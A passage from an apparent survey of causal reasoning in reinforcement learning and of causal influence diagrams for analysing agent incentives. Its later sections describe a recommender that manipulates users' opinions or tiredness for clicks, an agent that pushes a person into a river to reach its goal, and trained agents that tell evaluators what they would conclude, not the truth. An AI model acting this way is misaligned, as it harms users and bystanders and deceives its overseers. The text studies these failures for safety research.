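The environments have to differ in the causes of the outcome but not in the mechanism that produces it. If half the doors were unlocked in both buildings, the empty set of predictors would also pass the test, and the method would find no causes. If the second building had stiffer hinges, the mechanism would differ and even the lock would fail the test. Testing for invariance would not have helped the CoinRun agents, because the coin was in the same place in every training level.

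Alimisis and Diou apply a similar idea to images. Their network encodes pictures taken before and after an action, then subtracts the first code from the second. Training encourages this difference to be sparse and to be similar whenever the action is the same, so that opening a door and opening a box give nearly the same result. They report that the network recognises actions better than earlier methods on unfamiliar pairs of object and action and on unfamiliar kinds of object. The network only recognises actions, so the result doesn't show that an agent would choose better actions.

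### Measuring what an agent can influence

At the start of training, a robot arm is rarely close enough to a block to move it. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, measure the arm's influence on an object j in a state s by

C_j(s) = I(next state of j; action | present state s).

I is mutual information, which here measures how much knowing the action helps predict what happens to the object. The actions are drawn uniformly at random, so the measure does not depend on the current policy.

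Empowerment, a closely related quantity, is the highest value the mutual information can reach under any policy, and is usually computed over the whole next state. If an agent can reliably bring about four distinguishable outcomes, its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The table compares the two measures for an arm with four actions, one for each direction in which it can push a block. For simplicity, empowerment here is computed over the block's next state only.

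| Situation | Result | Influence | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The block is out of reach | It stays still | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The block is in the open | Each action moves it to a different place | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| The block is in a corner | Two of the actions leave it where it is | 1.5 bits | 1.58 bits |
| The table shakes and the block is out of reach | It lands in one of four places at random | 0 bits | 0 bits |

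In the corner, empowerment is higher because the best policy makes the three possible outcomes equally likely. Influence cannot exceed empowerment and is easier to compute. On the shaking table, the block's position is as uncertain as it can be, but the arm has no influence over it.

Seitzer and colleagues estimate influence by training a network to predict the object's next position, sampling 64 actions, and comparing each action's prediction with the average over all 64. In a simulated pick-and-place task, the estimate detected influence with an average precision of 0.96 out of 1. A detector based on contact between arm and object scored 0.77, and one that measured only the object's unpredictability scored 0.73.

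They used the measure in three ways:

- *As a reward.* With no other reward, the arm learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp the block, lift it and hold it in the air. When they added the measure to the ordinary reward, the arm reached a 60% success rate four times faster.
- *To choose exploratory actions.* Picking the action with the largest expected effect on the block roughly halved the experience the arm needed.
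- *To select past experience for practice.* Replaying episodes with more influence made learning 1.5 to 2.5 times faster than a standard method of choosing what to replay.

With all three, the arm reached 95% success in 3,000 episodes. The method requires the designer to specify which parts of the state belong to which object, and it assumes that the agent observes the whole state.

The measure applies to situations and does not identify which particular actions were causes. An arm that is next to a block and moves away still counts as having influence, because a different action would have moved the block. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024) uses the same measure to create extra training data. When the arm has no influence on a block, the block would have moved the same way whatever the arm did, so a program can combine the arm's motion from one record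 with the block's motion from another.

Cao and colleagues combine empowerment with structure learning. Their agent first learns a dense transition model and a causal graph that masks some of the model's inputs. It then explores, favouring actions for which the model's predictions differ with and without the mask, and uses the new data to correct the graph. Finally, it learns the task, with a bonus for visiting states that the model predicts better without the mask, in case the graph is missing a real causal link.

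In the chemistry task with the most complex graph, the new method found 97% of the true arrows, compared with 92% for causal dynamics learning. About 3% to 4% of the arrows each method drew were false. Both methods were nearly perfect on simpler graphs. In familiar states, the new method predicted about as well as dense networks, except in the tabletop task, where it did better. In unfamiliar states, it remained accurate, unlike the dense networks. Each result comes from four training runs.

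Empowerment does not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, so a designer still needs a reward for the task. For example, a robot that can knock any one of four jars off a shelf has 2 bits of empowerment, even if all the jars should stay there.

### Separating an action's effect from luck

The credit assignment problem is to work out which of an agent's actions led to a reward. The usual approach makes an action more likely if the return that followed was above average, but the return also depends on luck. Counterfactual credit assignment compares the return with what the agent would have received in the same circumstances if it had acted differently.

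Suppose ordering umbrellas adds $20 to a shop's profit, while the weather adds or subtracts $100 with equal probability. An agent that compares average profits with and without the order needs about 200 days of each to estimate the $20 to within about $10. If it compares days with the same weather, the weather's effect cancels out, and in this example one day with the order and one without are enough.

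The agent can do this with any variable it observes after acting, as long as its action did not affect that variable. The weather meets this condition, but the number of umbrellas sold does not, because ordering more umbrellas helps make higher sales possible. Comparing only days with equal sales would therefore hide much of the benefit of ordering more.

When the agent cannot observe the luck, it can use a structural causal model to infer it, as in the example of the dark lamp. Different structural models can have the same transition probabilities, as the two models of a coin showed. Suppose the agent earns 1 when s' = 1. If the coin alone determines the result, the agent's choice never gets credit or blame. If the result is u XOR a, the choice gets credit of +1 for every win and −1 for every loss. Wins and losses each happen half the time, so the average credit is zero in both models. More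 generally, the average credit is right even if the model's assumption about the noise is wrong, as long as its transition probabilities are correct and nothing confounds the agent's actions. The wrong assumption can slow learning, but it does not change which action the agent ends up preferring.

### Planning when the environment may have changed

A delivery rover that learned to drive in mild weather may have to work on ice. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) treats such a change as an intervention on a partially observable Markov decision process whose transition model follows a causal graph. The rover maintains a joint belief b(s, σ), the probability that the state is s and the shift σ has occurred.

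Suppose a rover's command to move forward works 90% of the time on dry ground and 50% of the time on ice. Ice changes only the movement mechanism, making a move that would have succeeded on dry ground fail with probability 4/9. The probability of ice is initially 20%. If the rover tries to move and fails, the joint probability of ice and failure is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and that of dry ground and failure is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the probability of ice rises to 0.10 / 0.18, or about 56%.

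The rover can either cross a yard, which is worth 10 on dry ground and −6 on ice, or take a detour, which is worth 4 on either. If p is the probability of ice, crossing is worth 10 − 16p on average. This average was 6.8 before the test move, so crossing was better. After the failure, it is 1.1, so the rover should take the detour.

Each plan's value is a straight line when plotted against p, and the best achievable value at each p is given by the highest line. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the best achievable value has this shape, called piecewise linear and convex, for any finite number of steps and any set of shifts of the kind they define. Standard planning algorithms depend on this property, which some other ways of representing uncertainty about the transition model do not preserve.

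An unknown but fixed shift can be treated as one more hidden part of the state, which makes the result less surprising. The causal graph is useful because it lets the designer describe shifts one mechanism at a time. The planner still needs the original causal model and a list of possible shifts, and each additional shift makes the belief larger. The paper is theoretical and does not test a planner. It also shows that observations may not identify the shift exactly. For example, if a coin that used to be fair now comes up heads three times in four, someone may have turned half the tails into heads, but other changes would have the same effect.

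### A controlled test of causal world models

A coding agent might run a database update that silently removes a rule other services depend on, causing harm a step or two later. In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) asks whether causal structure helps an agent foresee such effects, and tests this in small simulated systems where the true consequences of every action are known.

The experiment uses seven random graphs, five with 10 variables and two with 20. The next value of each variable depends on a weighted sum of its causes, plus noise. The models learn from 10,000 steps, and in about half of these an intervention sets one randomly chosen variable. A planner then considers six possible actions, simulates each for three steps and rejects any that would push a chosen "safety" variable over a limit. If it rejects all six, it does nothing.

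The causal model has a separate small network for each variable and learns which arrows between variables to keep. When an action sets a variable, the model replaces that variable's mechanism. Madapathi compares this model with a plain neural network that predicts compressed states, a small Dreamer-style recurrent network, and a small transformer. Each of these three is also tested with a wrapper that overwrites the variables an action sets, so that the network only has to predict what follows.

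The score is the rate of safety violations, rescaled so that a planner with the true equations scores 0 and a planner that assumes actions have no effect scores 1. On one graph, these two planners broke the limit in 3.7% and 37.7% of cases, and the causal model broke it in 7.6%, for a score of about 0.11.

| Model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
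|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model of the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Best rival, with wrapper | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Causal model of learned variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The causal model found exactly the right graph in all 15 runs with 10 variables. With 20 variables, it missed two to four of the 56 or 66 arrows and added no false ones. It also had the lowest error in predicting three steps ahead in all 396 comparisons with other models.

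The causal model's safety advantage was less consistent. On 10-variable graphs with one variable set, it beat the best rival in only 8 of 15 paired runs, which is no better than chance. The clearest result on these graphs is for actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training and where reusing separate mechanisms should help most. The causal model scored 0.18 against 0.28 on these actions and was safer in 13 of 15 runs.

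Much of the advantage comes from applying the action to the right variable. The rival that scored 0.28 with the wrapper scored 0.40 without it, so the wrapper removed about half of the gap. When the causal model had to learn its own variables from the data, it did worse than all its rivals. An action that set the third observed variable changed the third learned variable, but nothing in training ensured that the two were the same. On the 10-variable graphs, this version got about eight arrows wrong on average.

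An earlier version of the study claimed that the causal model reduced safety violations 36-fold compared with a transformer, but Madapathi withdraws this claim. The original causal model had learned a graph with no arrows, and the earlier version wrongly presented its error of 8 on a graph with 8 arrows as a sign of accuracy. The original test also involved only direct effects, and its unsafe actions used values outside the training range. When Madapathi moved the unsafe values inside that range, the transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

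The corrected study is careful, but it has a single author, who works at the company ThinkingDBx, and all its data are synthetic. The simulated systems have the same form as the causal model, which gives that model an advantage. The models it was compared with were small, and the recurrent network had only as many hidden units as there were variables. The study therefore provides little evidence about the full Dreamer system.

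### The case for learning without a graph

Dreamer handles many kinds of task with a world model that has no explicit causal graph. MuZero, which also lacks one, learned its own model of Go, chess, shogi and Atari games and played them strongly by planning with that model. Neither system needed a designer to divide the world into variables.

If an agent sees the whole state and nothing hidden confounds its actions, a dense model with enough data on the relevant states and actions will, in theory, learn the right effects without built-in causal structure. The theorems of Richens and Everitt don't require a robust agent to have a causal architecture either, and the recurrent network that Dasgupta and colleagues trained had none.

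The amount of data needed depends on how varied it is. A few levels with the coin elsewhere helped the CoinRun agents far more than extra levels of the usual kind would have. Madapathi gives rough figures for three of the 10-variable systems. With two variables set and no wrapper, the best rival scored 0.27 after 10,000 training steps, while the causal model scored 0.29 after 500. The rival thus needed about twenty times as much data for similar safety. Both models improved with more data, but a gap remained at 10,000 steps.

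One result from the same study favours rich data over a sparse graph. Madapathi gave the models extra examples showing what would have happened under a different action with the same noise. A model with learned variables and no pressure to remove arrows then scored 0.20 when one variable was set, compared with 0.25 for the standard causal model (lower is better). But only a simulator can supply such examples, and they did not help the three rivals.

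### Results on shared benchmarks

Causal dynamics learning assumes a single causal graph, which can be a serious weakness when causes depend on the situation, as with a door that may be locked. In *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) train an agent to sort states into a few situations, each with its own graph. The agent earns a reward for intervening where it is unsure which arrows exist.

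They compared it with other methods on versions of the chemistry task in which the graph changes with the state of the objects. They created unfamiliar states by corrupting the values of two, four or six objects. They also used Magnetic, a simulated robot-arm task. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the chemistry task and the average reward in Magnetic. "Dense" means the better of two dense networks in each row.

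| Test | Dense | One fixed graph (causal dynamics learning) | A graph for each situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, 2 corrupted | 36% | 36% | 63% |
| Fork, 6 corrupted | 32% | 42% | 50% |
| Chain, 2 corrupted | 29% | 35% | 52% |
| Chain, 6 corrupted | 24% | 42% | 50% |
| Magnetic (reward) | 2.23 | 1.10 | 3.19 |

In the fork version with two corrupted objects, a model with a fixed causal graph predicted no better than a dense network. In Magnetic, an agent using a fixed graph earned only half as much reward as one using a dense network. The same method had recovered nearly perfect graphs in Cao and colleagues' chemistry tasks, where one graph was enough. Using a graph can therefore be worse than using none if the graph leaves out how causes depend on the situation.

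Zhao and colleagues' agent did best in every row, though its lead over an earlier method with several graphs is uncertain. In the first row, the agent scored 63% and the earlier method 58%, but results for both varied by 10 percentage points or more between runs. It is also unclear how much the agent's own interventions contributed. Removing one of the components that rely on them lowered accuracy to 48% in the first row but made almost no difference in the chain version.

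### When explicit structure has helped

In these experiments, explicit structure helped most when the test contained values or combinations of actions missing from training but the mechanisms stayed the same. In familiar states, dense networks often predicted just as well. The safety advantage was also larger in systems with 20 variables than in those with 10, when the data were the same and each action set one variable.

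The model also needs the right variables. Designers usually supplied them, as object positions or values the agent could set directly. Learned variables can also work, as when Cao and colleagues improved on an earlier causal method in a task with camera images and a distracting background video. Their image encoder was designed to recover the underlying variables, unlike the one that failed in Madapathi's study.

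A sparse graph may matter less than having a separate mechanism for each variable and applying each action to the right one. After 500 steps, Madapathi's causal model had not yet removed any arrows, but it was already safer than its rivals when an action set two variables. Its advantage at that stage came from those two features. Removing arrows mattered more with 20 variables and more data, where the model scored 0.40 on actions that set two variables and a version that kept every arrow scored 0.53.

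Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations in which researchers tested their own methods. A designer who knows which variables a robot's actions set can build in that knowledge with little effort, and the wrapper shows that even a dense model benefits from it. The case for learning a full graph is weaker when nobody knows the variables or when the causal arrows change with the situation.

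## Using causal models to predict and shape a trained agent's behaviour

Designers can draw a causal graph of the system an agent is part of, even if the agent has no causal graph inside it. The graph can show which parts of the world the agent would benefit from changing. If the designers want any of these left alone, they can change the agent's objective before training it.

### Diagrams with decisions and goals

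*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to predict and shape a trained agent's behaviour. These are causal graphs in which chance nodes stand for features of the environment, decision nodes for the agent's choices, and utility nodes for what training rewards. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent observes that variable before it chooses. Every variable except the decision has a structural equation. A policy supplies the missing equation and turns the diagram into an ordinary structural causal model.

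Their main example is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. Posts affect clicks by two paths:

- Posts → Clicks
- Posts → User's opinions → Clicks

The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but they do not want the system to change the user's opinions to get more clicks. Suppose the expected clicks per session are as follows.

| | Opinions unchanged | Opinions polarised |
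|---|---|---|
| Balanced posts | 5 | 6 |
| Polarising posts | 4 | 8 |

Balanced posts leave users' opinions unchanged and polarising posts polarise them, so the system gets 5 clicks from balanced posts and 8 from polarising ones. If it learns to maximise clicks, it will show polarising posts, even though users would click on them less if their opinions stayed the same.

Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. An agent has one on a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

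E[U when X takes the value that some decision d would give it] ≠ E[U],

where U is the utility, everything else follows the optimal policy, and both averages are conditional on what the agent observes. In the example, the optimal choice earns 8. If the posts stayed polarising but the user's opinions were what balanced posts would have made them, the system would earn 4. The two numbers differ, so the system has an incentive to control opinions.

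The causal diagram alone is often enough to rule out such an incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. (The choice of a whole policy in a Markov decision process counts as one decision.) No post can change the user's original opinions, so the system has no incentive to control them, even though they affect clicks. If there is such a path, some set of equations that fits the diagram produces the incentive, but the diagram does not show its strength. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that the same graphical criteria apply to a formal definition of intention.

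A related test shows which variables an optimal agent must respond to. Suppose a university trains a program to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Suppose also that race affects which school a student attends, the school affects grades, and gender affects neither. Every optimal predictor will respond to race through the school, but it need not respond to gender. Hiding the school from the program removes the incentive to respond to race. In other cases designers may want such an incentive, for example to make an agent respond to a shutdown button.

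### Leaving a path out of the objective

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the recommender's incentive to change the user's opinions by rewarding it for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts. The user's real opinions then don't affect the reward, but the recommender still has reason to choose posts the user would like, because these raise predicted clicks. The model must predict what the user would click on with their original opinions. Training it on users whose opinions earlier posts had already changed could bring the incentive back.

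Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this idea. They call part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. The agent evaluates each action by the return it would bring if the delicate variables took the values they would have had under a default action. If the default is to show balanced posts, balanced posts score 5 and polarising posts score 4. The system therefore shows balanced posts and gets three fewer clicks per session.

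The designers must specify which variables are delicate and choose a suitable default. They also need to know how the delicate variables would have developed under the default while the rest of the world responded to the agent's actual choice. When effects extend beyond one time step, experiments cannot determine this combination because it mixes two histories of the same user, so the designers need a simulator or further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the variables normally change, or holding them at their present values.

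Removing an agent's incentive to change something does not give it a reason to protect that thing. In one of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way, while an agent whose objective holds the person's position fixed takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, however, this second agent takes the short way, and its objective would not reward a rescue.

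The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variables are also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at them are unlikely to do harm. Suppose polarising posts would earn 5.5 clicks from users whose opinions stayed the same. The recommender would then show them for those clicks alone and polarise opinions as a side effect.

Farquhar and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in a simulation where users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. Their objective slowed the change in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and it added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still changed, as they did somewhat even when the recommender chose at random.

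### Finding the agent by experiment

Drawing an influence diagram requires knowing which variables are decisions and what those decisions are for. *Discovering Agents* offers an experimental test for identifying both, based on the idea that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences.

The test gives every variable a second variable, called its mechanism, which determines how the first variable depends on its direct causes. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. 25% of the time, it slips on ice and ends up on the side it didn't choose. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it tries to go right, and 0.3 if it tries to go left. The mouse should learn to go left if an experimenter moves the cheese so that it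 is usually on the left, or if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips 75% of the time.

These are interventions on mechanisms, because they last for many trials and the mouse can learn about them. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has learned its route, would change the result of one trial but not the mouse's rule. The paper gives an algorithm that recovers the arrows between mechanisms from such experiments, and another that uses those arrows to label the decisions and utilities. It proves that both work under its assumptions.

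By this definition, the whole reinforcement-learning training process is an agent, because training in a changed environment would produce a different policy. A policy with frozen weights usually is not. For example, the CoinRun policies learned to pursue a moved coin only if their training included levels where the coin had been moved. The recurrent network that Dasgupta and colleagues trained is arguably an agent even with frozen weights, since it could still adapt to new causal graphs.

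This also limits what we can predict about a trained system from an influence diagram. Instrumental control incentives are defined for optimal policies, so they describe what training encourages. A frozen policy may not be optimal, and it may keep pursuing something that no longer earns a reward.

### Predicting choices in a new environment

If an observer has watched an agent in one environment, how much can they predict about its choices in another? Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, answer this under three assumptions:

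- The agent acts as if it maximises expected utility according to some structural causal model, its world model. They make no claim about how the agent works inside.
- The agent is "grounded" in the training environment, meaning that its world model gives the correct probabilities for all the observed variables after each possible decision.
- The observer knows these probabilities, including those for the utility, but does not know the world model.

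Someone sets one or more variables to known values, and the agent takes this into account. The agent is "weakly predictable" if an observer can rule out at least one decision.

In their example, a medical system chooses between treatments A and B without access to the patient's blood pressure, which is normal in 40% of the training patients. Suppose all patients then start taking a second drug that makes their blood pressure normal.

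| | Recovery with normal blood pressure | Recovery with abnormal blood pressure | Overall in training | Possible recovery once everyone takes the second drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 1/2 | 1/3 | 40% | 20% to 80% |
| Treatment B | 1 | 1/3 | 60% | 40% to 100% |

The 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already normal should respond as before. Half of them recover with treatment A (20% of all patients), and all of them recover with treatment B (40%). But the training data do not show how the other 60% would respond with normal blood pressure. Perhaps all of them would recover, or none. They might not respond like the first group, because an unrecorded trait such as fitness could affect both blood pressure and recovery.

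The two ranges overlap, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both fit the training data exactly. Once everyone takes the second drug, treatment A cures 20% of patients and treatment B cures 80% in one model, while A cures 80% and B cures 40% in the other.

The agent is more predictable if the new condition was common in training. Suppose a share s of training patients had normal blood pressure, with the same recovery rates as before. Treatment B cures at least s of all patients, and treatment A cures at most s/2 + (1 − s). If s is more than 2/3, B is certain to be better, so the observer can rule out A.

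The paper's condition is exact for shifts that set variables to known values, because whenever it fails, some world model that fits the data would make the agent choose differently. Data from several environments narrow the range of models that fit. But if the observer and the agent know which mechanisms have changed but not how, no data from the original environment can rule out any decision.

The results also extend to agents that only roughly meet the assumptions. In the medical example, if the assumptions hold exactly, the agent's expected recovery rate for B is at most 0.4 below its rate for A. This bound rises to about 0.55 if the agent's probabilities can be wrong by up to 0.1 in total. If the agent pursues a proxy for recovery that is satisfied at least 90% of the time when a patient recovers, the bound is 0.64. If nothing is known about how the proxy relates to recovery, the bound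 is 1, which is no constraint.

Some of an agent's beliefs are even harder to infer. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can never tell from behaviour in the training environment whether, according to the agent's world model, a person would have done equally well had they belonged to a different group. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, the difference between the two outcomes could be anywhere in an interval of width 1 that includes zero. Beliefs about harm are somewhat easier to bound. In the medical example, the share of patients whom the agent expects to recover with A but not with B must be between 0 and 40%.

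These limits do not contradict the theorems on extracting a causal model from a policy, because those theorems require knowing the agent's responses to a large set of shifts.

### Asking the agent what it believes

One could train an agent to report its beliefs instead of inferring them from its choices, but this is hard when the trainers cannot check the answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* using two influence diagrams, one for the real environment and one for the agent's model of it. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's model, given what the agent has observed. A football referee who trusts and repeats a linesman's mistaken report is honest but not truthful.

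They assume that both diagrams contain the same variables, that the agent is never wrong about what it observes, and that every question names one variable unambiguously. During training, an evaluator rewards each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess.

Their example is a system that judges whether computer code is correct. A human engineer evaluates its answers, and the training set contains only code that the engineer judges correctly. Two policies then earn full reward:

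- Say whether the code is correct.
- Say what the engineer would conclude.

The policies differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Under the second policy, the agent would call that code correct even if its own model implied that the code had a bug.

The impossibility theorem generalises this example. Suppose the evaluator makes mistakes, but only outside the training conditions, and the training method may produce any agent that is optimal in training. Then the resulting agent may simulate the evaluator instead of being honest. This is a formal case of goal misgeneralisation, the failure seen in the CoinRun agents.

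A second theorem shows that if the agent can learn to predict the mistakes made during training, every agent that is optimal in training is dishonest. For example, if the engineer always misses a certain kind of bug, the system gets more reward by calling code with that bug correct. Random mistakes need not have this effect. If the engineer mislabels 10% of programs at random, the correct answer is still the best guess at the engineer's label. The theorem assumes conditions from Richens and Everitt's work, including that the agent's answer doesn't affect the environment variables that its reward depends on.

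The impossibility theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training may produce a dishonest agent, but not how likely this is. It also depends heavily on the assumption of indifference, whereas real training methods favour some solutions over others. The theorem does show that rewarding correct answers is not enough to guarantee honesty. Harder training examples help only if the evaluator judges them correctly. Otherwise, something other than the agent's behaviour in training has to favour honesty, such as a method that examines the agent's internal workings.

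More encouragingly, Friedl and colleagues also prove that if an agent's observations determine the true answer, and the agent is capable enough across different conditions, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.

### When the agent uses different variables

All these methods use variables that an analyst chose, but the agent acts on whatever its training has produced. Suppose the recommender's designers hold users' opinions fixed in its objective, but it learns to show posts that keep people awake, because tired users click more. The path Posts → Tiredness → Clicks is missing from the diagram, so the objective still rewards clicks gained this way. The system doesn't need a concept of tiredness, only some internal feature that predicts clicks. "Opinions" may also be as ambiguous as total cholesterol, since a user could become much angrier while their position on a political scale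 stayed the same.

Everitt and colleagues accept that an analyst must know the causal relations, but point out that these often follow from the system's design. This is a good reply in some cases. If a program calculates the reward from only the post and a frozen model of the user, the user's actual opinions and tiredness can't affect the reward, even if nobody thought of tiredness. Designers can check this by reading the program. The guarantee would fail if the agent could alter the program. Even if it held, the agent might learn to choose posts that the frozen model overrates.

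*Discovering Agents* responds that experiments can test a diagram, but the analyst must already have a way to measure and set each variable. An experiment that held opinions fixed would show that posts still affected clicks, but it would not reveal that tiredness was the reason.

The bounds in Bellot and colleagues allow the agent's variables to differ somewhat from the analyst's. They cover every world model that fits the data, and the noise terms in such a model can stand for any number of variables the analyst hasn't considered. However, the agent must interpret the new situation as the same intervention as the analyst does. If it took the second drug as a sign that a patient was seriously ill, rather than as something that changed only their blood pressure, the bounds would no longer apply.

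Richens and Everitt's theorems suggest another reply. If an agent is sufficiently adaptable, its policy encodes the causal relations between the analyst's variables, whatever variables the agent uses internally. Friedl and colleagues rely on this result when they link honesty to truthfulness, but a policy can encode a relation that the agent could not report.

Friedl and colleagues leave mismatched variables to future work, and ask what it would mean for an agent to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in its model. The code-judging system, for instance, might represent whether a program will pass its tests but not separately represent whether it is correct. An analyst could look for a map from the system's internal activity to "correct" and test the map by altering that activity, as with other causal abstractions. If no map passed the test, the system might still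 answer "yes" or "no", but its answer would not report a belief about correctness.
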